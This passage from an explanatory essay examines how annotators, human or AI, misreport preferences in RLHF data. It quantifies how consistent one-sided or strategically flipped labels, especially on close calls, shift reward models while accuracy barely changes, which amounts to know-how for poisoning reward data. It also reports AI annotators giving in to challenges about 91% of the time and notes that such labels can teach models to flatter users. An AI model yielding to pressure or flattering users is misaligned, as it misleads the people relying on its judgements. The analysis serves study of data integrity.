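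AI models agree with one another more than people do. *TaP* (2025) compared labels for 300 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. People and models agreed close to 80% of the time in some comparisons and up to 90.33% in others, while models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Models aren't paid, so using them as annotators removes the financial motive to misreport. But high agreement can also mean they make the same errors.

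AI labels can also change under pressure. Wu asked 15 models to choose between responses, and then had an experimenter challenge their choices. Among the 13 models whose tests had no procedural flaw, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This resembles the behaviour of a human rater who wants to avoid conflict, but it doesn't show that the models knowingly misreported. It is also weak evidence about ordinary labelling, where nobody challenges the model's choices.

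### How false labels change the reward model

Bad labels do more damage when they all favour the same response. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between their scores is

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.405$$

The table shows how the gap changes if 10% of annotators, drawn at random from the whole group, stop reporting sincerely.

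| What the 10% do | Share of choices for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer sincerely | 60% | 0.405 |
| Answer at random | 59% | 0.364 |
| Report the opposite of what they think | 58% | 0.323 |
| Always choose B | 54% | 0.160 |

Random answers reduce the gap by about 10%, while always choosing B reduces it by 60%. If more than one-sixth of annotators always choose B, the reward model gives B the higher score. No number of random answers can do this, because they only bring the share closer to 50%.

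The 10% who always choose B have so much effect because most of them would otherwise have chosen A. If they all preferred B anyway, always choosing it would not change the result. The damage therefore comes from people who choose B against their own judgement, perhaps because B is shorter and quicker to check, or because they expect a reviewer to prefer it.

A strategic annotator also has more influence in a smaller group. If one annotator in a thousand always chooses B, the gap only falls from 0.405 to 0.403. But if a developer has five specialists in a narrow field and one of them always chooses B, A's share falls to 48%, which puts B ahead. Experts who train models in their own profession therefore have more influence and, if they fear for their jobs, more reason to misreport.

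Wu measured the effect of false labels by training reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model, and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. In the example above, 25% wrong labels would halve it. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, because accuracy depends on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss that the gap had shrunk.

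Wu also found that reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when those labels were the closest calls, but left it largely intact when they were the clearest cases. False answers on close calls are also the hardest to detect, since honest annotators often disagree about such cases.

The errors also affected which responses were chosen. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. When a reward model was trained with half the labels reversed, its picks were no better than responses chosen at random. Yet its own scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so the selection appeared to be working.

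### When it pays to exaggerate

An annotator who already prefers B and wants the model to favour B has a reason to lie only if they can exaggerate how strongly they prefer it.

The Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference from how often people choose each option. Suppose nine annotators each choose A over B 60% of the time, and a tenth, who slightly prefers B, chooses A 40% of the time. If all ten answer sincerely, A's estimated score is 0.323 higher than B's. If the tenth annotator instead chooses B every time, the gap falls to 0.160, and that annotator's mild preference looks like a very strong one.

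Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who can misreport their preferences strategically. In their model, each annotator gives weights to certain features of a response, such as its length or politeness, according to how much they care about them. The developer estimates these weights from the annotator's choices and tries to train a system that maximizes annotators' average satisfaction. A strategic annotator can answer as if their weights were different.

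Two existing training methods designed for people with diverse preferences are provably not strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case make the trained system almost as bad as possible for the group. The proof uses an invented case where one annotator strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. It shows that this is possible in principle, but not how often real annotators would have such an opportunity or recognise it.

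Preventing exaggeration entirely can greatly reduce annotators' average satisfaction with the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. This follows from a classic result in voting theory that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can produce very bad outcomes for the group.

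They therefore propose a method that only approximately removes the incentive to lie. It takes the median of the annotators' estimated weights, because exaggeration moves a median much less than a mean. If five annotators give politeness weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the last annotator claims 50 instead, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. The most that someone can gain by lying shrinks as annotators label more pairs, provided that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others and that each annotator's comparisons cover the features well.

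Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary training, which pools everyone's choices without tracking who made them. They show that the trained model has the same average effect on people's welfare as a lottery that picks a random annotator for each question and follows that person's choice. If an annotator's honest choice is always the response they prefer, however slightly, they can't exaggerate the preference. Honesty is then the best strategy, because a false answer can only push the model towards a response they like less.

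This result assumes that preferences are again weighted sums of fixed features, that the training questions match those the finished model will face, and that annotators are perfectly consistent. If annotators waver on close calls, as real people do, someone can still exaggerate by never wavering. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the result then holds only approximately.

An annotator's incentive to misreport also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite research showing that standard training implicitly ranks responses by the Borda count, the rule used in the Carnegie Mellon ranking game. If the finished system always gives the top-ranked response, an annotator may gain by marking down the closest rival to the response they prefer. In the model by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the system gives each response as often as its score implies, so every honest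 vote has some effect. Real training usually pushes a system towards high-scoring responses, which makes the reassuring result less secure.

In both theories, a small gain is enough for annotators to lie. In practice, an annotator would have to care about the finished model, understand how training works, and be willing to give false answers for a tiny effect on it. In an ultimatum game run by Treiman and colleagues, most players didn't exploit a much simpler chance to train an AI to their own advantage.

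### Bad labels from honest annotators

Many bad labels come from people who have no settled opinion to misreport. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had judged the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, 20% of these repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36%.

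The 36% figure overstates the problem, because some of the paired requests weren't equally harmful and deserved different ratings. A better figure is 17%, the share of ratings that differed by more than 30 points in three pairs with the same meaning but different wording. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with dangerously increasing a nuclear reactor's power and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

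Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same annotator gave identical replies different ratings, to see why the ratings changed. In 57% of them, the material gave people little basis for an opinion. In another 32%, people could reasonably judge it in several ways. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

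Inconsistent ratings can change a dataset's overall labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority judgement of whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators had rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency didn't average out. These changes don't show that the original judgements were wrong, because consistent annotators may just be stricter. Nobody tested whether removing the others produced a better reward model.

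Careless clicking to save time could also explain some of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency also occurred among people who passed attention checks, and that it depended on the content and wording of the request. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, though someone can pass an attention check and lose interest later.

An annotator who misreports to push a model in a certain direction has a reason to give the same kind of answer every time. Removing inconsistent annotators would therefore leave that annotator in the dataset and give their answers more weight.

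People can also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. Wu's participants each chose the better response in 20 pairs and then explained their choices. Four of the 20 explanation pages showed the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps and often praised the response they had rejected.

The 91% suggests that many choices were weak or quickly forgotten, but it is not an error rate for preference labels, because nobody swaps responses in normal annotation. Written explanations also seem to be poor evidence of sincerity, since participants explained the swapped choices at about the same length and speed as their real ones. Some may have noticed the change and kept quiet. Nine of the 50 reported no swaps at the time but described the manipulation afterwards. Anyone who knowingly defended a choice they hadn't made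 was misreporting, perhaps to avoid bothering the researcher.

Working conditions might affect sincere judgements too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressed annotators may come to prefer different responses, and that the effect wouldn't average out if many worked under the same strain, but they have no data on this yet. They point out that preference datasets usually leave out how long an annotator had been working or what they had seen before, and sometimes who gave which label. Without such records, outsiders can't easily tell tiredness from cheating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite evidence that people tend to prefer responses that match a user's views. Such labels can teach a model to flatter users even if every annotator is sincere.

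### Public rankings and pressure from employers

The outcome motive is strongest where votes affect a company's reputation. On public ranking sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site ranks the models by these votes. A high rank can attract customers and investors, so the models' developers and their supporters have much the same motive as Threadless designers.

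A small share of partisan votes could matter when models are nearly tied. Suppose two models are equally good, but 1% of the votes comparing them always go to the first. The first model's share of the votes rises from 50% to 50.5%, a gain of about 3.5 points on the Elo-style scale that such rankings often use. That could decide the order of two closely ranked models, but it wouldn't lift a weak model to the top.

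Sites that rely on anonymous volunteers have fewer ways to protect themselves than employers do. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and gold questions are infeasible with ordinary users. It proposes sometimes showing users answers from two models, one of which is known to be better, and giving less weight to users who often prefer the worse model. This should reduce the influence of careless voters, but it is less suited to partisan ones, who may be able to tell good answers from bad.

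Annotators may also misreport for political reasons. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention that some could give false preferences to promote narratives they favour. A lone activist in a large group would have little effect, but many people with the same aim could shift the result, much as the annotators who always choose B do in the example. Sincere political disagreement can produce the same pattern, so a one-sided set of labels doesn't prove that anyone lied.

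An employer who wants a political slant can write it into the guidelines instead of asking annotators to lie. Annotators who follow those guidelines are sincere if everyone understands that the labels show what the guidelines require. The labels become misleading if the employer presents them as people's own preferences.

Contractors could face consequences for refusing such instructions. Katya asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation, and the contractors who spoke to Cox weren't allowed to talk to the press. If managers ask for judgements that annotators don't hold, the resulting errors will all be in the same direction. An employer that checks annotators' work by how well it agrees with its own judgements would then reward those who comply and remove those who answer honestly.
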